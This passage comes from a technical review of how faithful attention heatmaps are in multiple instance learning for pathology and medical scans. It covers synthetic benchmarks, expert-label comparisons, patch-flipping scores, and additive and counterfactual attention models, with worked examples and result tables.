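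A few very confident networks can also dominate an average. Suppose nine networks give an important instance a weight of 0.008 and an unimportant one 0.004, while a tenth gives them 0 and 0.30. The averages are 0.007 and 0.034, so the unimportant instance ranks higher even though nine of the ten networks rank them correctly. Haab and colleagues suspect that disagreement between networks explains the remaining failures and suggest a majority vote instead of averaging.

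The map averaged over all 20 networks may show more reliably where the tumour cells are, but it does not explain why any one network, such as the one a hospital uses for its diagnoses, gave its answer.

### What a low IAUC can mean

The IAUC tests whether the weights identify the important instances, not whether they are faithful to the model's decision. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, likewise distinguish the features responsible for a label in the data from those that influence the model's prediction. These features can differ even in synthetic data. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) cites experiments in which deep networks did not necessarily use the important features planted in a dataset, and *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How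 to Tackle it* (2023) warns that a model is not guaranteed to have learned the truth behind its data.

This gap is narrower than usual in the bags of Haab and colleagues, which contain no green ink. The instances within each population are random, so a network that labels every test bag correctly must respond in some way to the important instances, though not necessarily through its attention weights.

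In the "at least one" task with digits, suppose the encoder outputs 1 for a 3 and 0 for any other digit. With equal weights, the pooled value is about 0.5 for a positive bag and 0 for a negative one. A head that classifies bags with values above 0.1 as positive is always right, but the IAUC is 0.5. If the other digits each have twice the weight of a 3, the pooled value of a positive bag falls to about 0.33 and the IAUC drops to 0, but the classifications stay correct. In both networks, the embeddings distinguish 3s from other digits, and removing all the 3s would change a positive classification to negative.

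This is the equivalence between weighted and equal pooling from the worked calculation, and the design of the bags makes such a solution easy to reach in training, because a plain mean is enough when half the instances are important. If a large slide had only one important patch, a mean would nearly erase its signal, and training would be more likely to produce a model that relies on the weights. Haab and colleagues used attention pooling in all their experiments, so they did not test how well a mean would have done.

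A low IAUC therefore shows that the heatmap will mislead a reader looking for the important instances, but it does not prove that the network ignored them. Haab and colleagues warned that a researcher could, with some bad luck, base new biological hypotheses on a meaningless map. Their measure is the right one for judging heatmaps used this way. Finding out what the network relied on requires tests that alter the input, such as those of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who remove one component of their synthetic data at a time.

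### Expert labels on slides

Experts can also label single instances in real images. In *Sm*, Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues (2024) trained many models on whole-image labels and compared the models' attention values with expert labels of patches or slices. They used CT scans of heads with and without bleeding, prostate biopsies, and lymph nodes that may contain breast cancer (the CAMELYON16 dataset). In each cell below, the first number is the AUC for classifying whole images and the second is for picking out the diseased patches or slices.

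| Model | Head CT | Prostate | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL (the 2018 model) | 0.889 / 0.806 | 0.933 / 0.768 | 0.956 / 0.819 |
| ABMIL with smoothing | 0.888 / 0.798 | 0.943 / 0.799 | 0.976 / 0.960 |
| DSMIL | 0.689 / 0.554 | 0.921 / 0.765 | 0.947 / 0.760 |
| TransMIL | 0.883 / 0.732 | 0.933 / 0.751 | 0.973 / 0.781 |
| CAMIL | 0.889 / 0.760 | 0.938 / 0.785 | 0.984 / 0.742 |

The 2018 model's values of 0.77 to 0.82 are close to those Haab and colleagues found with the "at least one" rule. They stayed high on the lymph nodes, where tumour patches are rare, which is somewhat reassuring because the synthetic bags don't cover that case. But the best classifier was again not the best at locating the disease. CAMIL, which uses self-attention between patches, classified lymph nodes better than any other model in the table but was the worst at finding the tumour patches.

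Patches next to a tumour patch usually contain tumour too, and the smoothing relies on this. Before pooling, it replaces each patch's embedding with a blend of that embedding and those of its neighbours. On lymph nodes, this raised the patch-level AUC from 0.819 to 0.960. Because the network then pools these blended embeddings, a better match with the tumour's outline does not make the weights more faithful.

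*Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that models uncertainty in the attention scores. The network computes a mean and a variance for each score, draws several sets of scores at random, and averages the resulting predictions. Training also penalises differences between neighbouring patches' scores. This version raised the AUC for whole head CT scans from 0.879 to 0.902, with smaller gains on the two slide datasets.

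The 2025 paper evaluates the maps themselves only by visual comparison, using three positive images from each dataset. In one lymph node slide, none of the methods found the whole cancerous area, but the new model's variance was high where its map was wrong. Variance that reliably marked such errors would be very useful to a pathologist, but showing that it does would require measuring how well it separates wrongly scored patches from the rest over a whole test set. The paper also reports that the mean attention still does not match the patch labels in every case.

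### A baseline that ignores the image

Two studies from 2026 suggest that an AUC of 0.8 may be less impressive than it sounds. One of them, *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification* (Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues, 2026), compared learned attention with a fixed bell curve centred on the middle slice, using 21,744 head CT scans in which experts had marked every slice that shows bleeding. The bell curve doesn't use the image, but it identified the bleeding slices with an AUC of 0.850, compared with 0.736 for ABMIL, 0.792 for TransMIL and 0.831 for ABMIL with smoothing. It also put 70% of its weight on bleeding slices, compared with 55% for ABMIL and 36% for equal weights. Bleeding is most often visible near the middle of a head scan, so a map can match the experts' marks fairly well without any information about the patient.

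TransMIL also found the bleeding slices better than ABMIL did here, but the 2024 result on a much smaller set of head scans was the reverse. The effect of self-attention on such scores seems to depend on the data.

Mean pooling classified the scans as well as ABMIL (AUC 0.920 against 0.919), so by the test Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed for text, the task does not need attention. Over a third of the slices in a positive scan show bleeding, so the average keeps enough of the signal, much as in the synthetic bags. ABMIL's poor slice-level score may therefore be partly because concentrating the weights would have improved classification little during training.

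Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, extended the comparison to chest scans with blood clots in the lungs and abdominal scans with injuries. They also proposed *Normal Guidance*, which pushes the weights towards a bell curve whose position can change during training. The method calculates the mean and variance of the slice position under the current weights, then penalises the weights for departing from a bell curve with that mean and variance. Each cell again gives the AUC for whole scans, then the AUC for slices. The last row is an estimated ceiling from methods that use the experts' slice labels.

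| Method | Head | Chest | Abdomen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the scan | – / 0.850 | – / 0.780 | – / 0.573 |
| Mean pooling | 0.920 / 0.500 | 0.669 / 0.500 | 0.625 / 0.500 |
| ABMIL | 0.919 / 0.736 | 0.664 / 0.558 | 0.639 / 0.526 |
| TransMIL | 0.925 / 0.792 | 0.663 / 0.585 | 0.684 / 0.579 |
| ABMIL with Normal Guidance | 0.925 / 0.871 | 0.678 / 0.866 | 0.651 / 0.663 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.927 / 0.896 | 0.700 / 0.871 | 0.776 / 0.717 |

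On chest scans, Normal Guidance raised the slice-level AUC from 0.558 to 0.866, but the scan-level AUC by only 0.014. As with the synthetic bags, networks with almost the same accuracy can have very different attention maps.

With an AUC of 0.678, the chest network is poor at telling which patients have a clot, so it can hardly be recognising clots reliably. Its weights may instead be highest in the part of the chest where clots usually occur, which would be enough for a high slice-level score within positive scans. A doctor who saw the map might reasonably assume that the network had found the clot. Harvey and colleagues also state that closer agreement with experts does not by itself mean that the highlighted slices caused the prediction.

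Their synthetic test shows that attention weights can also score low because the attention layer lacks information it needs. In each positive bag of 20 to 60 instances, 12 neighbouring instances have one feature shifted by half a standard deviation, and everything else is random noise. ABMIL's weights picked out those 12 with an AUC of only 0.546. ABMIL scores each instance alone, and the shift is so small that no method that does this could exceed an AUC of $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.64. The best possible method, which also uses neighbouring instances, reaches 0.884, so most of ABMIL's shortfall comes from scoring instances without their neighbours. Normal Guidance did not help ABMIL here, with an AUC of 0.541.

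Like Haab and colleagues, Harvey and colleagues score the weights only in positive bags. They say it is an open problem what attention should look like in a negative bag.

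## The 2026 benchmark of heatmaps on tissue slides

In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) removed patches from slides to test whether a network relied on the tissue that its map highlights, which expert labels can't show. They compared six kinds of map on ten tasks and found that attention maps were often not much better than random ones, while three other methods did clearly better.

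### Sixty settings

Four of the tasks are classification, two are regression (predicting a number), and four are predicting how long patients will survive. Some tasks are nearly solved, while in others the outcome is barely predictable. The table gives the lowest and highest performance among the six networks trained for each task. Performance on regression is measured by the rank correlation between predictions and true values. Performance on survival is measured by the *C-index*, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the network puts in the right order. Guessing gives a C-index of 0.5.

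| Task | Performance |
|---|---|
| Tumour in lymph nodes (CAMELYON16) | AUC 0.97–1.00 |
| Two types of lung cancer | AUC 0.86–0.98 |
| Human papillomavirus (HPV) in head and neck cancer | AUC 0.88–0.92 |
| Mutation of the TP53 gene in lung cancer | AUC 0.62–0.71 |
| Activity of the AURKA gene in breast cancer | Correlation 0.65–0.69 |
| DNA repair deficiency (HRD) in breast cancer | Correlation 0.60–0.63 |
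| Survival with breast cancer | C-index 0.58–0.65 |
| Survival with brain cancer | C-index 0.74–0.76 |
| Survival with kidney cancer | C-index 0.68–0.71 |
| Survival with colorectal cancer | C-index 0.58–0.64 |

Even a faithful heatmap of a network with a C-index of 0.58 reveals little about what makes a cancer deadly, because the network itself predicts survival poorly.

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues ran each of ten tasks with two fixed encoders, UNI2 and Virchow2, and three networks for combining the patch embeddings, for a total of 60 settings. The first network is ABMIL, the 2018 model. The second is a transformer, in which patches exchange information through self-attention. The third is a Mamba network, which processes the patches as a sequence, carries a running state from one to the next and then applies attention pooling. The 60 settings are not all independent, because three of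 the tasks use the same collection of breast cancers.

### Six ways to score a patch

All six methods explain the combining network and the head, and leave the encoder out.

*Attention* maps show the pooling weights for ABMIL and the Mamba network. A transformer has several layers of self-attention, so its map comes from *attention rollout*, which multiplies the layers' weights together. Rollout assumes each layer keeps half of a patch's old embedding and mixes in the other half according to the attention weights.

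*Squared gradients* show the strength of the output's response to a patch, but not its direction.

*Gradient times input* works as it did for text and can give a patch a negative score.

*Integrated gradients* is also the same method as for text, with all-zero embeddings as the baseline.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, distributes the output backwards through the network. Each unit passes its share to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed, so the patch scores should add up to the output. At an attention layer, LRP treats the attention weights as constants.

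*Single* runs the network on a bag that contains only one patch and uses the output as that patch's score. Early and colleagues proposed it in 2022. It needs one run per patch, but the runs are short because the bags are tiny.

For ABMIL with a linear head, three of these methods reduce to quantities from the worked calculation. The attention map shows the weight $a_k$. LRP shows the contribution $a_k v_k$, apart from the head's constant. Single shows the value $v_k$, because the only patch in a bag always has a weight of 1. It therefore ignores the attention weights, which makes its later success with ABMIL surprising.

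### Digits with known evidence

Much of the same team had adapted LRP to these networks two years earlier, in *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024). They argued that hidden yes-or-no labels for patches do not suit most tasks in pathology. For example, a strong immune response may support a prediction of longer survival while an aggressive tumour on the same slide supports a shorter one. They replaced the labels with *evidence scores*, which are positive for instances that support the bag's label, negative for those that count against it and zero for irrelevant ones. An instance's score may depend on what else is in the bag.

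They tested the explanation methods on bags of 30 handwritten digits, for which they could define which digits count as evidence. In the first task, the class depends on whether the bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. In the second, a bag is positive if it contains more distinct digits from 4, 6 and 8 than from 5, 7 and 9. In the third, a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive numbers between 0 and 4, so a 4 is evidence only if the bag also contains a 3.

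The score in the table is the average of how well the highest explanation scores pick out supporting digits and how well the lowest pick out opposing digits. A perfect score is 1. Each cell gives the result for ABMIL and then for the transformer.

| Method | 8s and 9s | More of 4, 6, 8 | Consecutive numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.42 / 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
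| Single | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.73 / 0.77 |
| LRP | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.77 / 0.81 |

Attention is only slightly better than random when digits can count for or against the label. This is partly due to the scoring, which requires opposing digits to rank last, even though an opposing digit that strongly affects the output should get a large attention weight. Single gives a digit the same score in every bag, so it cannot reflect that a 4 matters only when the bag also contains a 3, but it still came close to LRP in that task.

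### Patch flipping

Nobody knows the true evidence scores for a real slide, so both papers remove patches instead. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues call their procedure *patch flipping*:

1. Rank the slide's patches by their scores on the map and divide them into 100 groups of equal size.
2. Remove the group with the highest scores, run the network on the remaining patches and record the output. Continue with the next group until the bag is empty. For the empty bag, the network receives an array of zeros.
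3. Start again from the full slide and remove the groups from the lowest scores upwards.
4. Calculate the area under each of the two curves and subtract the first from the second.

The result is the *symmetric relevance gain*, or SRG:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=0}^{100}\Big(f(X_m^{\text{lowest first}}) - f(X_m^{\text{highest first}})\Big),$$

where $X_m$ is the slide without its first $m$ groups and $f$ is the network's output. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly when the highest-scoring patches go first and stay high when the lowest-scoring ones do. A large SRG is therefore good.

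This example uses an invented slide with five patches, so each group is a single patch. The network is ABMIL with a linear head whose constant is zero.

| Patch | Attention weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | −2 | −0.80 |
| B | 0.30 | 4 | 1.20 |
| C | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.05 | −1 | −0.05 |

The output for the full slide is 0.50. Attention ranks the patches A, B, C, D, E. LRP and Single both rank them B, C, D, E, A. The next table shows the output as patches are removed.

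| Patches removed | Attention, highest first | Attention, lowest first | LRP or Single, highest first | LRP or Single, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.17 | 0.58 | −1.00 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.65 | −1.55 | 2.45 |
| 3 | −0.33 | 0.57 | −1.89 | 3.00 |
| 4 | −1.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum divided by 5 | 0.33 | 0.06 | −1.19 | 2.42 |

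The SRG is 0.06 − 0.33 = −0.27 for attention and 2.42 + 1.19 = 3.61 for the other two. The attention map scores low even though it correctly gives its largest weights to A and B, the two patches with the largest contributions in absolute value. This is because A counts against the prediction, so removing it first raises the output from 0.50 to 2.17.

### Where attention ranked

An SRG is in the units of the network's output, which differ between a survival risk and a gene's activity, so raw values can't be compared across tasks. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues instead compared six methods and a random map with one another slide by slide. For each pair, they calculated an effect size from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and counted anything above 0.5 as strong. By their formula, the effect size is about 0.87 if one method does better on every slide. It depends mostly on how consistently one method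 beats the other and much less on the size of the difference, but a second measure, based on the median difference, gave the same pattern.

Single, LRP and integrated gradients formed one group, and attention, gradient times input, squared gradients and the random map formed another. On average, the first group outperformed the second with strong effect sizes, while differences within each group were weaker. On a ranking from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), Single averaged 1.8, LRP 2.1 and integrated gradients 2.8. The remaining three methods averaged between 4.4 and 5.9.

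Klaus-Robert Müller co-wrote both papers as well as the 2015 paper that introduced LRP. But a simpler method beat LRP overall, which makes it less likely that the team's preferences shaped the result.

The best method depended most on the combining network. Single did best for ABMIL and the Mamba network, and LRP did best for the transformer. The choice of encoder made little difference. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues recommend LRP for transformers. For the other two networks they recommend Single, especially in regression and survival tasks. They recommend integrated gradients if the better methods are too hard to implement, and advise testing several methods on each new application.

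Attention was more competitive in classification. Only two of the 60 settings departed from the division into groups in significance tests, and both involved finding tumour in lymph nodes. In those two, one with ABMIL and one with the Mamba network, attention did not differ significantly from integrated gradients. A lymph node without tumour mostly lacks evidence for tumour rather than containing evidence against it, so a map that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of evidence loses less there.

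The 2024 results on slides fit this exception. Hense and colleagues removed patches only in descending order of score, and only on slides the network had classified correctly. The table gives the average output during removal, so lower is better.

| Task and network | Random | Attention | Single | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph nodes, ABMIL | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Lymph nodes, transformer | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
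| Lung cancer type, ABMIL | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Lung cancer type, transformer | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| HPV, ABMIL | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| HPV, transformer | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| TP53, ABMIL | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| TP53, transformer | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

Hense and colleagues concluded that attention was not faithful outside the simple tumour detection task, which is harsher than their results justify. Attention did much better than random on lung cancer types with ABMIL and on TP53 with both networks. It also beat Single on TP53 with the transformer, but it was never close to LRP.

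Integrated gradients did much worse in 2024, when it averaged between 0.88 and 1.00 on the four tasks with the transformer, about as bad as random. The encoder, the training settings and the test have all changed since, so it is unclear why it improved. It was in the leading group in 2026, but it may not do as well with every transformer.

### Breast cancer and kidney cancer in detail

One of the two settings that Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues discuss at length is an ABMIL network that predicts HRD, a score for faults in DNA repair. The score may help identify patients who would benefit from drugs called PARP inhibitors. Clinicians treat a score of 42 as the cut-off, so the team trained the network to predict the difference from 42. Positive evidence then means tissue that pushes the prediction above the cut-off.

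Single and LRP beat all the other methods here, with moderate to strong effect sizes. The difference between the two was negligible, but Single was ahead more often, with an average rank of 1.5 against 2.1. Attention was no better than random on many slides. In the example slide, which had a predicted score of 43.8 and a true score of 44, Single and LRP highlighted the same parts of the tumour. Unlike Single, LRP also separated a smaller area of opposing evidence from a larger area of irrelevant tissue. The attention map highlighted broadly similar structures but did not show which ones raised or lowered the score.

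The other setting is a transformer that predicts the survival of patients with kidney cancer. It divides time into four periods and estimates a *hazard* for each, the probability that a patient who has survived so far dies in that period. The probability of surviving to the end of a period is the chance of surviving that period multiplied by the chances of surviving all earlier ones. The risk score is minus the sum of these four probabilities. If every hazard were 0.5, the survival probabilities would be 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, and the risk score would be −0.94. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues use hazards of 0.5 as the reference between low and high risk.

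LRP did best in this setting, with an average rank of 1.4 against 2.3 for Single. In an example kidney slide with a risk score of −0.63, LRP and Single highlighted similar high-risk areas, whereas attention highlighted considerably different structures. The attention map for the breast cancer slide mainly lacks positive and negative signs, while the one for the kidney slide also seems to pick the wrong tissue.

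### Are the shrunken bags natural?

Removing patches may leave a bag that is very unlike the training data, even though the networks accept bags of any size and the removed patches don't need to be replaced. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues make too strong a claim when they argue from these two properties that removing patches does not create out-of-distribution inputs.

Both teams trained their networks on samples of 2,048 patches per slide. The slides in the 2024 study had about 10,500 patches on average. Once the test has removed about 80% of the patches from a slide of that size, the bag is smaller than any training sample, and the last bag before the empty one has only about 105 patches. The outputs for the full slide and the empty bag don't affect the SRG, because both runs start with the full slide and end with the empty bag, so these outputs cancel.

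A bag's small size alone does not seem to confuse the networks much. When Hense and colleagues removed patches at random, the average output on lung cancer types stayed at 0.98 with both networks. But a random sample keeps the slide's usual mixture of tissue. If patches are instead removed in order of a good map's scores, lowest first, the bag may contain only tumour near the end, which never happens in a real slide because tumour there is surrounded by other tissue.

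Transformers can respond oddly to tiny bags. On one slide in the 2024 paper, a transformer gave the whole slide a score close to 0 for HPV, but gave every patch on its own a score between 0.95 and 0.97. Hense and colleagues saw the same on various other slides. This could not happen in ABMIL with a linear head, because its output for a slide, before the sigmoid, is an average of its outputs for the single patches. The transformers' odd responses may be why Single worked less well for them. They also mean that the last steps of patch flipping can measure how a transformer reacts to tiny bags more than why it classified the slide as it did.

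As with the removal tests on text, the comparison between methods is more reliable than any single score. Stopping the test when the bag reaches the size of a training sample would show whether the ranking depends on the steps after that point.

### A missing sign or the wrong patches

A map can get a low SRG in patch flipping because it chooses the wrong patches, lacks a sign, or both, and the SRG alone isn't enough to tell which. In the five-patch example, the missing sign accounts for the whole difference. Giving each attention weight the sign of its patch's value would produce the order B, C, D, E, A and raise the SRG from −0.27 to 3.61.

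The penalty is fair if readers take red to mean "supports the prediction", as many do, but less fair if they only want to know where the network got its information. A better test for that purpose would remove the patches with the largest weights and measure how much the output changes in either direction.

The benchmark did not include attention weights with signs added, so we can't tell how much each fault contributed to attention's poor result. Signs alone are not enough, since gradient times input has them and was still in the weaker group. Serrano and Smith's removal tests on text had the same built-in disadvantage for attention, and Liu and colleagues found that multiplying attention by the gradient improved it greatly there.

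Single also gets a better SRG than LRP in some cases where LRP is more useful. For example, another invented slide has three patches and an output of 1.47.

| Patch | Attention weight | Value | Output if only this patch is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.01 | 10 | 1.38 |
| Q | 0.59 | 3 | −0.73 |
| R | 0.40 | −1 | 3.12 |

The positive prediction depends on Q, since removing Q makes the output negative, while removing P barely changes it. LRP ranks Q first but has an SRG of 2.6, lower than the 4.2 for Single, which ranks P first. Single scores higher because P is the last patch left when patches are removed from the lowest score up, and by then P's attention weight has grown from 0.01 to 1.

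With a linear head, removing patches in Single's order, highest scores first, never raises the output, because the patch with the highest remaining value can't be below the average. Single's lead with ABMIL is therefore partly a result of how the test works. Single's map shows what the network would predict from each patch alone, which may differ from how the patch contributed to the prediction on this slide. But the lead over attention is too large and too widespread to dismiss on these grounds, especially as LRP, which does use the attention weights, has a similar lead.

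Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues list two more limits. The six methods give each patch one score, so they cannot show that two patches matter only together. Because the SRG depends only on the order of the patches, it does not test whether a patch with twice the score has twice the effect.

### Gene activity and HPV

Two case studies use the better heatmaps to study biology. In the first, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues took four breast cancer slides on which earlier researchers had measured gene activity at many points in the tissue. They cut each slide into regions of up to 10 by 10 patches and trained a transformer to predict a gene's total activity in a region. The transformer never received the activity of single patches, so the team could check whether the heatmaps recovered it.

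For the gene FASN, maps from LRP, integrated gradients and Single correlated with measured activity at 0.54 to 0.78 on three of the four slides. For ERBB2, the correlations were 0.37 to 0.64 on two slides, about 0.3 on the third and about 0.15 on the fourth. Attention maps had consistently lower correlations for both genes. These correlations measure how well the maps match the tissue, not how faithfully they explain the network's predictions. They come from four patients and two genes, chosen partly because the network could predict them well. The task also suits methods that score patches separately, because the label is a sum over patches.

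In the second case study, on HPV, the team took the 10% of patches with the highest LRP scores on each HPV-positive slide, counted their cell types and sorted the slides into groups. In one group, 44% of the cells were inflammatory cells inside the tumour, a known sign of HPV. In another, many were inflammatory cells outside the tumour, and every slide came from the tonsil. The network may have learned that tumours in the tonsil are often HPV-positive, which would be a shortcut like the green ink in the first section's example.

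A third group consisted mainly of tumour cells and included five HPV-positive slides on which a pathologist found none of the usual signs. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues suggest that the network may have detected patterns the pathologist did not recognise. The collection has only about 40 positive slides, so these groups are best treated as hypotheses. The team could test the tonsil shortcut by checking how often the network wrongly predicts HPV in tonsil tumours without the virus.

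### Planted marks

An earlier evaluation was more favorable to attention. In *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology*, Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues (2024) added misleading marks to CAMELYON16 slides and checked whether ABMIL's attention maps revealed them. They wrote the words "Clever Hans" on patches, blurred them or drew a red pen line on them. They marked only slides with cancer, so a network could learn to use the marks as a sign of cancer. In some experiments they marked every cancer slide and varied the share of patches marked. In others they varied the share of cancer slides marked and marked half the patches on each of those slides.

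The networks generally became more accurate as the number of marks increased, which confirmed that they were using the marks. Albuquerque and colleagues then ran the networks on each test slide with and without marks and kept only the slides where the marks changed the prediction. This strengthens the design because the marked patches on those slides are known to have affected the output. A map passed if marked patches were more common among the 20% of patches with the largest weights than on the slide as a whole.

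When the marks were more common, more maps passed and the weights changed more between the two versions of a slide. Albuquerque and colleagues conclude that attention maps "generally highlight relevant regions", but that their robustness depends on the type and number of misleading features.

The threshold for passing is low. If half of a slide's patches carry a mark, a map passes when 51% of its most attended patches carry one. If every patch carries a mark, no map can pass, because the share among the most attended patches cannot exceed 100%. Albuquerque and colleagues also tried a more realistic change, removing patches with large nuclei from the cancer slides. This reduced accuracy more than removing patches at random. They could not score the maps in that experiment because their measures compare the same patches before and after a change.

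The two evaluations conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Albuquerque and colleagues tested ABMIL on tumour detection in lymph nodes, one of the two settings where attention matched integrated gradients in the 2026 benchmark. Their marks could push the prediction only towards cancer, so an unsigned map lost no information. They also tested only whether the most attended patches did better than chance, whereas patch flipping tests the order of all the patches. Both teams found that the quality of a map depends on the setting, and their results support using attention to look for misleading features in a tumour detector. Only the 2026 benchmark covers regression and survival, where attention did worst.

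## Models changed so that their weights carry the evidence

The 2026 benchmark compared ways of explaining finished networks. Other researchers change the network or its training so that the numbers on a map have a known relation to the output. Their results need careful interpretation, because a model trained to depend on its top patches will probably do well on a test that deletes those patches. A test is more informative if the training did not already reward what the test measures.

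### Scoring each patch before adding

Javed, Juyal and colleagues, in *Additive MIL* (2022), swapped two steps of attention pooling. An ordinary network adds up the weighted embeddings and applies the head $g$ to the total. An additive network applies the head to each weighted embedding and adds up the results:

$$\text{ordinary: } g\Big(\sum_k a_k h_k\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{additive: } \sum_k g(a_k h_k)$$

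Patch $k$ contributes $g(a_k h_k)$, and the output is exactly the sum of these contributions. With a linear head, the two formulas agree apart from the head's constant, and the contribution is the usual $a_k v_k$. The swap matters for heads with hidden layers, which Javed and colleagues used. A patch with almost no weight still contributes about $g(0)$, so if $g(0)$ isn't zero, thousands of ignored patches can together contribute substantially to the output.

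A head with one output per class gives each patch a positive or negative contribution to each class. On a kidney slide containing two cancer subtypes, the additive maps showed one region counting towards clear cell cancer and another towards papillary cancer. The maps also helped explain mistakes. The network had misclassified one papillary tumour as chromophobe, a third subtype, because adrenal gland tissue raised the score for that class. It had classified a healthy lymph node as malignant because of the node's germinal centres, which are normal clusters of dividing immune cells. Javed and colleagues found the same pattern on several other slides.

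They also state a theorem that the contributions are proportional to *Shapley values*. A patch's Shapley value is the average change in the output when the patch joins the bag, taken over every order in which the patches could join. The theorem holds only if the attention weights stay at their full-bag values. Suppose two patches have equal scores and values of 4 and 2, the head is linear with no constant, and an empty bag gives 0. The contributions are 2 and 1, and so are the Shapley values if each weight stays at 0.5. If the network instead recomputes the softmax for each smaller bag, the Shapley values are 2.5 and 0.5. The contributions in an additive map therefore sum exactly to the output, but they do not predict how the output changes when someone removes a patch and the network recomputes the weights.

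### What the additive form gives up

In an additive network, the head receives each weighted patch separately, so it cannot respond to a combination of patches. In the worked calculation, the head multiplied the two entries of its input. Two equally weighted patches, (2, 0) and (0, 2), were averaged to (1, 1), and the output was 1. In an additive network, the same head receives (1, 0) and (0, 1) separately and returns 0 for each, so the network's output is 0.

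Patches can still influence one another through the softmax denominator or through an encoder with self-attention. Javed and colleagues made an additive version of TransMIL, whose encoder uses self-attention. Its patch contributions also add up exactly, but each belongs to a contextual embedding, which can include information from other patches, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of the tissue at that position.

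Javed and colleagues found no dataset on which the constraint clearly hurt performance, though they said one might exist. Later results suggest that it hurts performance when the label depends on combinations of instances. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) reused the consecutive-numbers task from the 2024 digit experiments. The additive network had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.86 for ABMIL and 0.95 for TransMIL. ABMIL's result varied by about 0.06 between runs, so only the gap to TransMIL is convincing.

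On real slides, making ABMIL additive changed the AUC from 0.946 to 0.941 for lung cancer types and from 0.978 to 0.983 for kidney cancer types. The AUC for tumour in lymph nodes rose from 0.750 to 0.846, which Javed and colleagues attribute to less overfitting. They report no error bars, and both lymph node figures are low by current standards. With a newer encoder, Chraki and colleagues measured 0.987 for ABMIL and 0.982 for the additive network.

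To test the maps, Javed and colleagues had a pathologist outline the tumours on the lymph node test slides. They compared contributions and attention weights from the same network, so a difference in accuracy between networks could not affect the result. They scored the maps by the area under the precision–recall curve (*AUPRC*), which is 1 for a perfect map. For a random map, it is about the share of patches with tumour, often under 1% on these slides. Contributions scored 0.42 and attention weights 0.36.

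The model was trained without the outlines, so this is an independent test of whether the map finds key instances. Javed and colleagues also present, as evidence of faithfulness, a plot in which the summed contributions rise in a straight line with the network's output. The model's definition guarantees this line, however poor the network is.

### Rewarding attention for its effect on the answer

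Additive networks change the formula but not the training goal. Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) changed the goal in *Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning For Digital Pathology*. Their method, CIA-MIL, measures attention's contribution by comparing the prediction under the learned attention weights with the prediction under random ones, and training optimises that contribution. The contribution is close to zero if almost any weights would give the same prediction, as in many of the text classifiers of 2019.

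Chraki and colleagues tested CIA-MIL on breast cancer types, lung cancer types, TP53 mutations and tumour in lymph nodes, with one encoder trained on everyday photographs and one on tissue images. In experiments they describe as qualitative, removing the most attended patches reduced CIA-MIL's confidence more than ABMIL's.

Random weights show whether attention matters but give no hint about where it should go instead. In CAR-MIL, the same team therefore replaced them with a second set of learned weights. The network has two attention branches, which share the embeddings and the head. The main branch makes the prediction, while the *counterfactual* branch should have similar attention scores but lead to a different prediction. Training minimises

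$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \alpha \log\Big(1+\sum_{c\neq y} e^{\Delta_c-\Delta_y}\Big) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} |s_k-s'_k|.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss for the main branch, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of the other two terms. $\Delta_c$ is the main branch's output for class $c$ minus the counterfactual branch's, and $y$ is the true class. If the two branches give identical outputs for a tumour slide with two possible classes, the middle term is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If the main branch's output is 3 higher than the counterfactual branch's for "tumour" and 1 lower for "healthy", the term falls to 0.02. The last term keeps the attention scores $s_k$ and $s'_k$ of the two branches close. A variant compares the directions of the two score vectors (their cosine) instead of the absolute differences.

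The next table, from CAR-MIL, compares the methods when they all use the same tissue encoder. The columns for breast type, lung type, TP53 and lymph nodes give AUC, and the one for breast lesions gives balanced accuracy. The last column gives the AUPRC of the attention weights for finding tumour patches in lymph nodes.

| Method | Breast type | Lung type | TP53 | Breast lesions | Lymph nodes | Tumour patches |
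|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | 0.953 | 0.976 | 0.740 | 0.382 | 0.987 | 0.932 |
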